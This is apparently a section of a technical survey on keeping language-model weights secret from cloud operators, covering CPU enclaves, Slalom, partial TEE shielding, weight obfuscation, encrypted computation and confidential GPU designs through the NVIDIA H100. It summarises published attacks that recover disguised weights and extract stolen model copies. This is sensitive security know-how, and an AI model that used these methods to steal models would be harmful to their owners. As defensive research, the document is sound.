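Scrambling the layout of GPU memory does not protect the weights from an adversary who runs the host. The owner can still leave the GPU outside the protected boundary by running the whole model on a protected CPU, giving the GPU only part of the model or a disguised version of it, or computing on encrypted data. On many machines, these are the only options. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that mature TEEs for GPUs exist mainly on NVIDIA's recent server models, which rules out phones, laptops and much of the older hardware in data centres.

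### Running the whole model on the CPU

If the model stays in a CPU TEE, the weights never leave memory that the CPU encrypts. Chrapek and colleagues measured the overhead of this approach on two Intel servers, one with two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530 processors and the other with two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580s. Both types of processor have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), circuits that speed up matrix multiplication. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

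On a single processor, SGX had a performance overhead of 4.8% to 6.2% and TDX had one of 5.5% to 10.7%, compared with the same machine without protection. Part of TDX's overhead (1.8% to 5.4%) came from using a virtual machine, which most cloud customers do anyway. Text still appeared much faster than human reading speed, which Chrapek and colleagues put at 200 milliseconds per word. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%.

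Performance was worse when a model used both processors, with an overhead of 12% to 24% for TDX and up to 230% for SGX. The hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between the processors, and the TEE software often placed data in memory attached to the wrong one. The 70-billion-weight model missed the 200-millisecond target.

The earlier formula, T_max ≈ B / S, suggests that this model would struggle even without a TEE. The eight memory modules attached to each processor in the smaller server have a combined peak of about 307 GB per second, or 614 GB per second for the pair. At 16 bits per weight, the model occupies 140 GB, so

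T_max ≈ 614 / 140 ≈ 4.4 tokens per second,

or at least 228 milliseconds per token. The 16 GB example model does much better. One processor could generate up to 19 tokens per second, although the bound for an H100 is 209.

The small overheads that Chrapek and colleagues report therefore leave out the largest overhead, which comes from giving up the GPU. Research on phones and other small devices usually includes it. In *LoRO*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report that a model running entirely inside a TEE has 112 times the normal latency, apparently measured against an unprotected GPU.

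A CPU can still be cheaper for light use. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with the 7-billion-weight model at cloud rental prices. For one request at a time, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as a CPU with TDX, because most of the GPU's capacity sat idle. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. With four requests at a time, the GPU went from 86% more expensive than the CPU to 10% cheaper when the input length doubled.

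CPU inference is therefore practical for models of up to perhaps 13 billion weights, with short prompts and few simultaneous users. It also needs a processor with AMX. When Chrapek and colleagues turned AMX off, latency for models with 8-bit weights rose by as much as 1,700%, partly because the software had no efficient alternative.

### Slalom: hiding the input from the GPU

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying inputs by matrices of weights, in steps called linear layers. The non-linear steps between them, such as setting negative numbers to zero, take little computation. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found that these steps made up about 1.5% of the computation in the image classifier VGG16. Their system, Slalom, runs the non-linear steps in an SGX enclave and sends the multiplications to an ordinary GPU.

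The enclave hides each input x by adding a random vector r, and later subtracts the effect of r from the GPU's answer:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the input x is (3, 5) and the enclave picks r = (4, 1). The GPU receives x + r = (7, 6) and returns W(x + r) = (20, 25). The enclave subtracts Wr = (9, 7), which it has already computed, and gets Wx = (11, 18). Slalom does the arithmetic modulo a prime slightly below 2^24, which makes every possible value of x + r equally likely. x + r therefore reveals nothing about x to the GPU, as long as the enclave never reuses r.

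The method saves time because the enclave can compute Wr before the user sends anything. When the input arrives, the enclave only has to do an addition and a subtraction.

The GPU might also return a wrong answer, so the enclave checks the result with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a secret random vector s and computes sW in advance. It then tests whether s·y equals (sW)·x, where y is the GPU's answer. With s = (2, 1), sW is (5, 5), and both sides equal 40 for the correct answer (11, 18). If the GPU had returned (11, 19), the left side would be 41. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the check takes 8,192 multiplications, while recomputing the answer would take 16.8 million. A wrong answer occasionally passes by chance, so Slalom checks each layer twice with large random numbers. Tramèr and Boneh calculate that the GPU has less than a 1 in 22 billion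 chance of having a false result accepted in a 50-layer network.

On a desktop computer with a Titan XP GPU, Slalom ran VGG16 10.7 times as fast as the enclave alone, with both the hiding and the checks turned on.

However, the GPU needs the weight matrix W in plaintext to do the multiplication. Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom for cases where the model is public or belongs to the server's operator, and they state that it does not hide the weights from the GPU. A model owner who used it on a rented server would reveal every weight matrix in the model to the operator.

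Some newer systems for language models have similar aims. *SpliTEE* (2026) protects users' prompts from a provider that owns both the GPU and the weights. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) also protects users' data, by multiplying the model's intermediate values by a secret matrix before they reach an ordinary GPU.

The enclave could try the same trick on the weights by adding a random matrix R:

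(W + R)x − Rx = Wx.

But Rx depends on the input, so the enclave cannot compute it in advance, and computing it takes as much work as computing Wx. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this method secure but self-defeating, because the GPU no longer saves the enclave any work. Faster schemes have to hide fewer weights or disguise them less thoroughly.

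### Keeping some of the layers in the TEE

Several research groups proposed keeping only the most sensitive parts of a model in the TEE. They assumed that a thief could learn little more from the rest than from the model's answers.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by dividing published schemes into five types and attacking one example of each. The attacker downloaded a public model with the same architecture, copied in the weights visible on the GPU, and trained the result on the victim model's answers to a set of queries less than 1% the size of the original training data.

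The table gives results for ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The last column is an average over three models and four datasets, and compares the copies' accuracy with what the attacker achieved when the TEE held everything.

| What the TEE keeps | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Average relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 times |
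| The last layer | 87.55% | 3.92 times |
| The first four layers | 93.94% | 4.03 times |
| The 1% of weights with the largest values | 89.92% | 3.91 times |
| A random 20% of layers, with the others multiplied by a secret number | 92.61% | 3.76 times |
| The non-linear layers, with the others disguised | 91.58% | 4.28 times |
| The whole model | 19.88% | 1.00 times |

Every partial scheme gave the attacker a copy far closer to the unprotected model than to the fully protected one. Zhang and colleagues explain that private training changes weights throughout a model, so any layer on the GPU contains some of what the owner wants to hide. The attacker can get much of the rest from the public model.

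Moving more layers into the TEE helps, but there was no reliable way to predict how many were enough. For AlexNet, another image classifier, a scheme that protects the final layers had to cover the whole model on two datasets but only 39% of the computation on the other two.

Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the model before training instead. Their system, TEESlice, puts an unchanged public model on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the TEE. Stolen copies were only 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen under full protection, with no measurable loss in the model's accuracy. This suits a company that adapts a public model, but a developer that trains a model from scratch has no public part to put on the GPU. The experiments also covered only image classifiers, and the additions may not stay small for a language model.

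### Disguising the weights of language models

For language models, researchers have mostly tried to disguise all the weights that go to the GPU. The TEE or the owner transforms each matrix with a secret key, the GPU multiplies by the transformed matrix, and the TEE corrects the result. The correction must take much less computation than the multiplication, which severely limits which transformations can be used. Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes use only four operations: reordering a matrix's columns, multiplying each column by a number, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a low-rank matrix.

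Reordering and scaling leave the direction of each column unchanged. Suppose a public model has the column (3, 4), private training changes it to (3.1, 4.0), and the scheme multiplies it by 5. The GPU then holds (15.5, 20). This column is about five times as long as the public one but points in almost the same direction, so an attacker can match the two. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this weakness in an attack called ArrowMatch. According to Liu and colleagues, it worked against five widely used defences.

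Wang and colleagues then proposed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each. On a real SGX machine, ArrowCloak reduced overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with keeping the whole model in the enclave.

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. Because every column contains some multiple of the same vector, an attacker can find that vector's direction by analysing the whole matrix at once. The attacker then removes it, matches the columns to the public model as before, and works out the scaling. The attack needed no queries to the victim model and matched at least 99.92% of the columns. The rebuilt classifiers, which included versions of BERT and GPT-2, gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

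A more complicated mask offers some protection. When Liu and colleagues used 512 secret directions instead of one, a rebuilt BERT model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers. But the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, and each extra direction adds to the TEE's computation.

In LoRO, Xiong and colleagues also add a low-rank matrix, and they report latency only 1.49 times normal. A month after the attack on ArrowCloak, Zhou and colleagues published a method that extracts working copies from models protected by LoRO, ArrowCloak and another scheme, TSQP. The method compares several disguised versions of the same matrix, which the attacker can collect because some schemes change their keys regularly. They tested it on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. They also designed a stronger disguise that reduced the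 copies' accuracy, on average, to what an attacker could achieve from the model's answers alone. But they tested the disguise only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it, and they do not claim it is secure in general.

Both attacks start from the public model that the owner fine-tuned, so a model trained from scratch would not be vulnerable to them in their current form. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a public model. It targets TransLinkGuard, a scheme that reorders the weights and uses Slalom-style random vectors to hide the order. Each random vector needs its own precomputed correction. Computing a new correction for every token would be too slow, and storing enough of them would take too much memory. Practical versions therefore prepare a small set of vectors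 and their corrections at startup, then mix them in random proportions.

The random-looking mixtures all lie in the small space that the original vectors span. An attacker who records enough traffic can identify that space, remove the noise and recover the secret order. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They report that the attack also scales to models with 405 billion weights. The same shortcut let them defeat the integrity checks in TSQP and another scheme, Soter, by telling test inputs apart from real ones.

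Researchers claim that newer schemes avoid these problems. *Amulet* (2025) claims provable security for the entire model with only two exchanges between the TEE and the GPU per inference. Zhou and colleagues did not include it in the seven schemes they analysed. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, argues that earlier schemes were either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and proposes another design. Because ArrowCloak and LoRO were broken so quickly, an owner should probably wait until independent researchers have tried to break these newer schemes before relying on them.

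### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can hide data from a computer without trusted hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on ciphertext and produce an encrypted answer without the key. In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a random-looking share of the data and compute the answer together.

Whether these methods protect the weights depends on who encrypts what. In homomorphic encryption, the user usually encrypts the prompt and the server processes it with plaintext weights. This hides the prompt from the operator, who can still see the weights. Tramèr and Boneh describe Gazelle, a 2018 cryptographic system, as protecting the user's data from the server and the model from the user, while the server still sees the model. The owner could encrypt the weights too, but then someone with the right key would have to decrypt each answer.

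Multi-party computation can hide weights by splitting them between servers. A weight of 5 might become 12 on one server and −7 on the other. For an input of 3, the servers compute 36 and −21, which add up to the correct answer, 15. A full system also splits the input, which requires the servers to exchange messages during the calculation. Different operators must run the servers, because anyone who obtains both shares can add them and recover the weight.

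These methods are much slower than a TEE. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation* reports that both typically have more than 100 times the normal latency and describes them as impractical for interactive language models. Chrapek and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 10,000 times for homomorphic encryption, with simple image classifiers taking minutes per input. Applying these factors to the H100's theoretical minimum of 4.8 milliseconds per token for the example model would give about half a second to 48 seconds per token. This is a rough guide, because the figures are general estimates and the slowdown varies greatly with the model and method. Chrapek and colleagues add that homomorphic encryption does not show whether the server did the correct calculation.

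### Secrecy, speed and hardware

| Approach | Are the weights secret from the operator? | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in a CPU TEE | Yes, if the TEE holds | 5% to 11% slower than the same CPU unprotected, but far slower than a GPU | Recent server CPU, preferably with AMX |
| Slalom | No | 4 to 11 times as fast as an SGX enclave alone | CPU with a TEE and any GPU |
| Some layers in the TEE | Only those layers | Depends on how much the TEE keeps | CPU with a TEE and any GPU |
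| Disguised weights | Doubtful; attacks have broken several schemes | As little as 1.49 times normal latency, according to Xiong and colleagues | CPU with a TEE and any GPU |
| Encrypted computation | Only if the weights are encrypted or split | Roughly 100 to 10,000 times slower | Any processor; splitting needs independent operators |

An owner with a small model and light traffic can keep the weights secret on a CPU today. On a phone or laptop, where the practical alternative may be no protection, disguising the weights makes stealing them take some work. But a cloud operator has the time and skill to run the published attacks on disguised weights. To serve a large model at GPU speed without exposing its weights to the operator, the owner needs a GPU that can hold a key and block the host from accessing GPU memory.

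## What must an accelerator do to join the protected boundary?

A GPU that could hold a key and keep the host out of its memory would close the largest gaps along the weights' path, but the operator could still replace the GPU's firmware, forge a command or rent the GPU to someone else afterwards. The table lists seven requirements, each with an attack that would still work on an accelerator that met only the other six.

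| Requirement | Attack if only this is missing |
|---|---|
| Device memory closed to the host | The host reads the weights through a BAR window |
| Root of trust and signed firmware | The operator installs altered firmware that copies out the weights and still reports that protection is on |
| Attestation | The host assigns the guest a GPU with its protection switched off |
| Keys shared only with the guest | The host poses as the GPU, agrees on a key with the guest and decrypts the weights |
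| Encrypted, authenticated and replay-proof data and commands | The host forges a command that copies the weights to unprotected memory |
| Memory erased before reuse | The GPU's next user finds the weights in memory |
| Protected links between accelerators | A probe or a compromised switch between two GPUs records what they exchange |

Microsoft drew up a similar list when it planned confidential GPUs for its Azure cloud. It also wanted the operator to keep enough control for routine administration, and it ruled out protections that would slow the GPU significantly, raise its power consumption or require major changes to its architecture.

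### Where the requirements interlock

Closing the BAR windows does little to protect the weights if the host's driver can still write the GPU's page tables. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) points out that such a driver can map a victim's page into the address space of another GPU program. That program can then read the weights without any request crossing a BAR window. To close device memory to the host, the accelerator must therefore also prevent the host from writing the page tables.

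The key exchange has to be tied to the attestation report. Otherwise the host could forward a genuine GPU's report to the guest and then exchange keys with the guest in the GPU's place. Graviton prevents this by having the GPU create the key, encrypt it with a public key supplied by the guest, and sign a report containing the encrypted key and a hash of the public key. The host cannot decrypt the key, and if it substitutes its own public key, the hash will not match the guest's key.

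Commands need as much protection as data, because a GPU executes any valid command, including one that copies data out of its memory. Even a genuine command can do harm if the host records it and sends it again. Suppose the guest orders the GPU to copy a buffer of encrypted results to main memory. If the guest later reuses that buffer for plaintext weights, repeating the command would copy the weights to main memory. Graviton includes a counter in the encryption of every command, so the GPU can detect commands that are repeated, dropped or out of order.

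### Graviton: a guard inside the GPU

Graviton mainly changes the command processor, the part of a GPU that receives commands and passes them to the engines that compute and copy. The driver still chooses where in memory to put each tensor, but it can update the page tables only through the command processor. The command processor keeps a private list of each page's owner and will not map a page that belongs to another owner. To free a page, the driver needs an authorisation code that only the owner's program can compute. The list takes 8 bytes for every 4-kilobyte page, or 0.2% of memory, which would be about 160 MB on an 80 GB H100.

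If the owner's program has crashed, nobody can supply that code. The driver may then reclaim the pages without it, but only after the command processor erases them. A hostile host can use this to interrupt the service, though it gains no data.

A second change is in the circuit that receives PCIe requests, which must check each host request and block any whose address falls inside a protected region. The chip also needs a secret key, which the manufacturer burns in, as the root of trust for attestation.

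To load the 34 MB example tensor, the guest first sends a small decryption program to the protected region and requests a hash of it from the command processor to check whether the host has altered it. The guest then encrypts the tensor and puts the ciphertext in ordinary shared memory. An encrypted command makes the GPU copy the ciphertext into the protected region, where the decryption program checks it and replaces it with plaintext.

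Volos and colleagues deliberately left the weights in plaintext in GPU memory. They concluded that encrypting that memory would use too much capacity and bandwidth. They also judged it extremely hard to open the chip package and probe the connections between the GPU and its stacked memory, so they trusted everything inside the package. They excluded side channels from their threat model and left communication between several GPUs to future work.

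Outsiders cannot reprogram a commercial GPU's command processor, so the researchers used an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black and emulated the new commands in software on the host. They report overheads of 17% for an image classifier, 26% for a financial program and 33% for a second neural network. The 17% figure depends on a hypothetical circuit for decrypting commands. Without it, the classifier's testing phase, which resembles inference, was 57% slower. About two-thirds of that slowdown came from authenticating commands, because the model ran many short GPU programs. Language models also launch many small operations for each token, so they would probably need such a circuit too.

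Loading was much slower, with a 64 MB transfer taking 177 milliseconds instead of 11. At those rates, the 16 GB example model would load in about 42 seconds instead of 2.6, which is acceptable for a model that then runs for weeks. Neither the CPU nor the GPU had circuits for all of the cryptography, so purpose-built hardware should be faster.

*Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) identifies two more practical drawbacks. The owner must trust the GPU's runtime library, and developers have to modify their applications to use its secure functions.

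### HIX: a guard in front of the GPU

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposes HIX, a design that leaves the GPU unchanged and modifies the machine around it. HIX moves the critical parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave. The CPU records which addresses lead to the GPU and which enclave owns them, and its address-translation circuit blocks any other software from using those addresses. The root complex, which connects the CPU to PCIe, also freezes its routing settings so that the operating system cannot redirect the GPU's traffic to another device.

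The CPU does not protect the staging buffer, so the guest encrypts the data and a program on the GPU decrypts it, much as in Graviton. Before accepting any work, the enclave resets the GPU and checks its start-up firmware. If the operating system kills the enclave, the GPU stays locked until someone cold-boots the machine, which clears its memory.

HIX needs new CPU instructions, so Jang and colleagues emulated the processor and connected it to a real GeForce GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. Nine benchmark programs ran 26.8% slower on average. One that moved 256 MB to the GPU and did little computation on it ran 154% slower, while a large matrix multiplication in a separate test slowed by only 6.3%. Serving a language model is more like the matrix multiplication, because the weights are sent to the GPU only once.

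HIX's main weakness is physical attacks, which its threat model excludes. All of its access checks happen in the CPU and the root complex, so an interposer in the GPU's slot can bypass them and send its own read requests to the GPU. An unmodified GPU would answer with plaintext. The GPU also has no key from its manufacturer, so an imitation device could presumably take its place in the key exchange. Unlike Graviton, HIX protects only against an operator who attacks through software, not one who taps or tampers with PCIe.

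### Telekine: hiding when the GPU works

Encrypting commands does not hide when they are sent or when the GPU finishes. Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) showed in *Telekine* that this timing can reveal a user's input. They ran ResNet50, an image classifier, on an AMD GPU and recorded how long each GPU program took. From these times alone, they could tell which of two categories an image belonged to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and which of four categories 42% of the time. They suspect that timings differ between images because multiplications by zero finish faster. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs.

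Telekine removes the pattern by sending commands of a fixed size at a fixed rate. The client is the user's own computer, which runs the application and the GPU library. In neural network tests, it sent 512 launch commands every 15 milliseconds and moved 1 MB in each direction every 30 milliseconds, filling gaps with dummy commands and data. Only the GPU has to be trusted in the cloud, where a relay program passes on ciphertext.

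Training three image classifiers this way took 10% to 22% longer than on a local, unprotected GPU. Inference on single images slowed far more. ResNet50's response time rose from 20 to 273 milliseconds over a simulated long-distance connection because each request had to wait for its slots in the schedule. With 64 images at a time, the increase was 67%, and over a real internet connection between two Texas cities it was 4%.

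For Telekine, Hunt and colleagues assumed a protected GPU like Graviton instead of building one, and they simulated its decryption of commands in the relay. They accept that the schedule may reveal the general type of work, since different types run best on different schedules. Their attack exposes inputs but not weights, so an owner who cares only about the weights has less reason to accept Telekine's delay. Fixed timing might still hide some of the signals that DeepSniffer used to recover a model's architecture.

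### Software checks on existing GPUs

New chips take years to reach data centres, so other researchers looked for protection that would run on existing hardware. *SAGE* (2022) uses an SGX enclave on the host to check code on an ordinary NVIDIA GPU. The enclave first establishes a small piece of trusted code on the GPU. That code then confirms that the owner's program is unmodified and runs without interference.

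Software attestation of this sort usually depends on timing. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the device computes a checksum over its own code. A device running altered code needs extra time to produce the right answer. The method uses no secret key, so it needs no special hardware. But the verifier must know exactly how fast the genuine device is, and an operator who can swap in a faster one may be able to hide the delay.

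Honeycomb, by Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), analyses each GPU program when it loads. The analysis has to show that the program cannot reach memory outside its own area, which avoids repeated checks during execution. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Honeycomb combines SEV-SNP with AMD GPUs, and two small monitors intercept all traffic between applications and the GPU. The owner has to trust the monitors but not the much larger GPU drivers. Like Graviton, Honeycomb trusts the memory in the GPU's package. Wu, Tian and Kim, in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, also use SGX enclaves to avoid hardware changes.

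LITE, also described in the survey, keeps data encrypted in the GPU's memory and caches. GPU programs decrypt it with ordinary arithmetic circuits just before use, so plaintext exists only in registers and a small working memory on the chip. This would protect the data from someone who probed HBM. But the GPU would have to decrypt all 16 GB of the example language model on every pass, more than fifty times a second at the H100 speeds given earlier.

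HETEE avoids changes to individual chips by adding new equipment to the rack. A security controller assigns GPUs to the rack's servers for either confidential or ordinary work and keeps the two apart. The owner then has to trust the controller.

### Arm devices and other accelerators

GPUs in phones and other Arm devices usually share main memory with the CPU, so the weights don't cross PCIe to separate HBM. However, the operating system controls both the shared memory and the GPU's access to it.

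CAGE lets Arm's confidential VMs use a Mali GPU of this type. The ordinary operating system keeps the bulky GPU software and uses a stand-in, called a shadow task, to handle the parts of a job that don't depend on secret data. The secret data stays in the confidential VM. Arm's Granule Protection Check, a hardware feature that restricts access to each block of physical memory, keeps untrusted software out and gives each VM its own view of GPU memory. CAGE adds only 1,301 lines of code to the monitor, Arm's most privileged software.

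CAGE was 2% to 13% faster than an earlier Arm design, StrongBox, on six benchmarks, partly because it moves data into protected buffers without extra encryption. This result is of little help in estimating how much slower CAGE is than an unprotected GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* generally warns against comparing overheads across designs, because each group used different hardware and test conditions. CAGE also depends on future Arm devices encrypting their memory, because memory outside the processor's package is exposed to probing.

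TNPU addresses that physical risk for neural processing units (NPUs), chips built for neural networks. It protects memory outside the chip and divides each tensor into tiles. Each tile has a version number, which is recorded in a table in the CPU's protected memory. If an attacker restores a tile's old contents, the version no longer matches the table. Weights suit this scheme because their version stays the same throughout inference.

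In 2023, Graviton co-designer Vaswani and his colleagues published a confidential computing design for another AI chip, Graphcore's intelligence processing unit (IPU). Gu and colleagues observe that researchers can generally customise the hardware of IPUs and NPUs more freely than that of commercial GPUs.

### Why the chip had to change

| Design | What changes | What enforces the protection | Main weakness |
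|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | GPU command processor and PCIe circuit | The GPU | Needs a new GPU; no protected links between GPUs |
| HIX | CPU and PCIe root complex | The CPU | Physical attacks on PCIe and GPU memory |
| Telekine | Timing of commands; application moves to the client | Client and a protected GPU | Slow for single requests |
| SAGE | Software | SGX enclave and checking code on the GPU | No hardware identity for the GPU |
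| Honeycomb | Software | SEV-SNP and two monitors | Relies on checks outside the GPU |
| CAGE | Software, on new Arm processors | Arm monitor and memory checks | Needs future memory encryption |

Like HIX, software-only designs are vulnerable to an operator who can open the machine, because an ordinary GPU cannot distinguish an interposer's requests from the guest's. Encrypting the requests would help only if the GPU had a private place to store the key and a circuit to check every incoming request, and software cannot add either to a finished chip.

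An accelerator must also prove that it is genuine. A guest can verify this by a signature only if the chip holds a secret that the operator never had access to, and the practical time to install one is during manufacture. The survey's comparison of eleven designs accordingly lists SAGE as needing extra support, such as the security hardware in NVIDIA's H100, for attestation and secure management of GPU resources.

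Software checks may be enough to stop an operator who never touches the hardware, but a model owner who rents a server usually cannot verify that nobody will open it.

Gu and colleagues call the fixed design of commercial GPUs one of the greatest obstacles to this research and say that only manufacturers could remove it. The necessary changes appear modest. Graviton leaves the GPU's cores, memory controller and address-translation circuits unchanged, and most of its additions are checks at the edge of the chip. Microsoft worked with NVIDIA on a first protected mode for the A100, and NVIDIA's next generation, which includes the H100, brought the first commercial version of confidential GPU computing.

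This solution requires the owner to trust the manufacturer too. Volos and colleagues assume that the GPU's firmware is sound and that nobody tampered with the package during assembly. They note that the company assembling the package could break the second assumption by inserting an extra chip between the GPU and its memory. Attestation might not reveal the extra chip, because the GPU's key and firmware would still be genuine.

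## How does NVIDIA's confidential computing mode work?

NVIDIA added the missing protections to the H100 and its other Hopper-generation GPUs. In confidential mode, an H100 shares secret keys with the guest, decrypts the guest's data as it arrives and blocks the host's access to the memory that holds the weights. Most programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU computing, run without changes.

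NVIDIA has published overviews, talks and patents, but it keeps most of the firmware and some of the driver software closed. Many of the public details come from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, recorded the closed software's calls to an encryption library, and compared the results with the patents. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s with 80 GB each. It could not yet run the mode across several GPUs, so they assigned a single H100 to each of two confidential VMs, which ran different versions of the driver. They could observe the traffic between the open drivers and the GPU, but had to infer what happens inside the chip and in the closed CUDA software.

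### Starting from signed firmware

The host turns on confidential mode by writing the setting to a small permanent memory on the GPU and then resetting the GPU (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023, *Hopper Confidential Computing*). A dishonest host could leave the mode off, but the GPU's attestation report records the setting, so the model's owner can see that it is off and withhold the weights. The host also cannot switch the mode off while a model is running, because the change takes effect only after a reset, and every reset erases the GPU's memory and keys.

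Four kinds of engine on the chip share the work.

| Engine | Role in confidential mode | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware | Checks signatures |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the guest | Encrypts and decrypts |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, checks commands and erases memory | Decrypts and checks, but cannot encrypt |
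| Copy engines | Move data between main memory and GPU memory | Encrypt and decrypt |

Which tasks the FSP and SEC2 each perform is partly guesswork. According to Gu and colleagues, the 2023 talk described the FSP as setting up the mode and producing attestation reports, while NVIDIA's patents assign both tasks to SEC2. They suspect that NVIDIA moved these functions as the design developed. The difference does not affect security much, because the owner has to trust both engines anyway.

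NVIDIA must sign every piece of firmware. Code fixed in the FSP checks the FSP's own firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip also checks it. The FSP then starts the GSP, which starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so the guest has to pass it to the GPU through memory that the host can alter. The driver tells the FSP where to find the first firmware image and supplies its hash and signature. The FSP copies the image before checking the signature so that the host can't swap the image between the check and the launch. Once launched, this first image copies and checks the rest of the GSP's firmware.

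### Agreeing on 44 keys

The driver and the GSP next agree on a secret through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard protocol that lets a device prove its identity and set up keys. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the session uses a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret even if others can read their messages.

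Suppose the driver and the GSP start with the public numbers 23 and 5. The driver picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder of 5^6 divided by 23, which is 8. The GSP picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5^15 divided by 23, which is 19. The driver then computes 19^6 and the GSP computes 8^15, and both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23. The host has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not the shared secret 2. With numbers this small, the host could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real exchanges use numbers far too large for that. The host could also pose as the GPU during the exchange, so the guest has to check the GPU's certificate.

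The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from this shared secret. Gu and colleagues found 44 of them on an H100.

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management calls, with one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers, with one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Two kinds of memory error report | 2 |
| SEC2 | Data and commands from applications and from drivers | 4 |
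| SEC2 | Commands to erase memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Transfers in each direction, for applications and for drivers, on eight engines | 32 |

In each pair of SEC2 keys, one encrypts data and the other signs commands. All six keys protect traffic from the guest to SEC2, and there are none for the other direction because SEC2 cannot encrypt its replies.

### The protected region and its firewalls

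In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region (CPR), which holds the weights, the key-value cache and the running GPU programs. A small area remains outside the CPR for data that other devices need to access, such as encrypted commands.

A firewall on the PCIe side blocks every CPU request for the protected region, whether it comes from the host or the guest, so the firewall does not need to identify the sender. The guest can still reach the region through the GPU's own engines, which require the right keys. Another firewall blocks requests from other GPUs over NVLink.

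The GPU also restricts its own engines. Compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic, can't read or write outside the protected region. If a faulty GPU program attempts to write weights to unprotected memory, the GPU stops it with a memory fault. Copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they must encrypt any data that leaves the protected region.

The host still needs some control over the GPU, for example to reset it, so a circuit called the BAR0 decoupler leaves a few control registers open and hides the rest. Gu and colleagues tested the decoupler by repeating their scan of the BAR0 window with confidential mode on.

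| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The decoupler hid nearly everything, including the error codes, so an attacker who reads a zero cannot tell whether it comes from a hidden register or an unused address. But 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what they all do. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why each one needs to stay accessible. Their scan only read the registers, so it did not show which of them the host can change.

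NVIDIA also closes several other routes. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, server motherboards usually have a management processor with its own network connection, through which a technician can inspect almost everything in the machine. In confidential mode, the GPU gives this processor only basic information about its health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a common hardware debugging interface, and the performance counters, which an attacker might use to infer what the GPU is doing. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, but the attestation report shows when a GPU is in that mode, so an owner can refuse to send weights to it.

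### One tensor's path to the H100

The 34 MB tensor from the earlier example starts in the guest's private memory. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, encrypts the tensor and writes the ciphertext into the staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU reads the ciphertext across PCIe by DMA, decrypts it and stores the plaintext in the protected region. The host can still read the staging buffer, but the buffer now contains only ciphertext. An interposer on the PCIe link also captures only ciphertext.

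The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. Like the cipher that garbled the weight 0.5 in the earlier example, it flips bits according to a secret pattern. It derives this pattern from the key and a number called the initialisation vector (IV). The copy engine has the same key and IV as the driver, so it can produce the same pattern and flip the bits back to recover 0.5.

Encryption alone would not stop the host from changing the weight. The first bit of a bfloat16 number is its sign, so if the host flipped the first bit of the ciphertext, the GPU would recover −0.5 instead of 0.5. The host could do this without knowing the key or the weight. AES-GCM therefore also computes an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key and the ciphertext. The copy engine recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ.

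NVIDIA's documents describe this route but not which of the 44 keys it uses. Gu and colleagues think the key is one of the copy engines' keys for application data. They saw the closed-source CUDA driver fetch those keys and call encryption functions with them, but could not follow the transfer.

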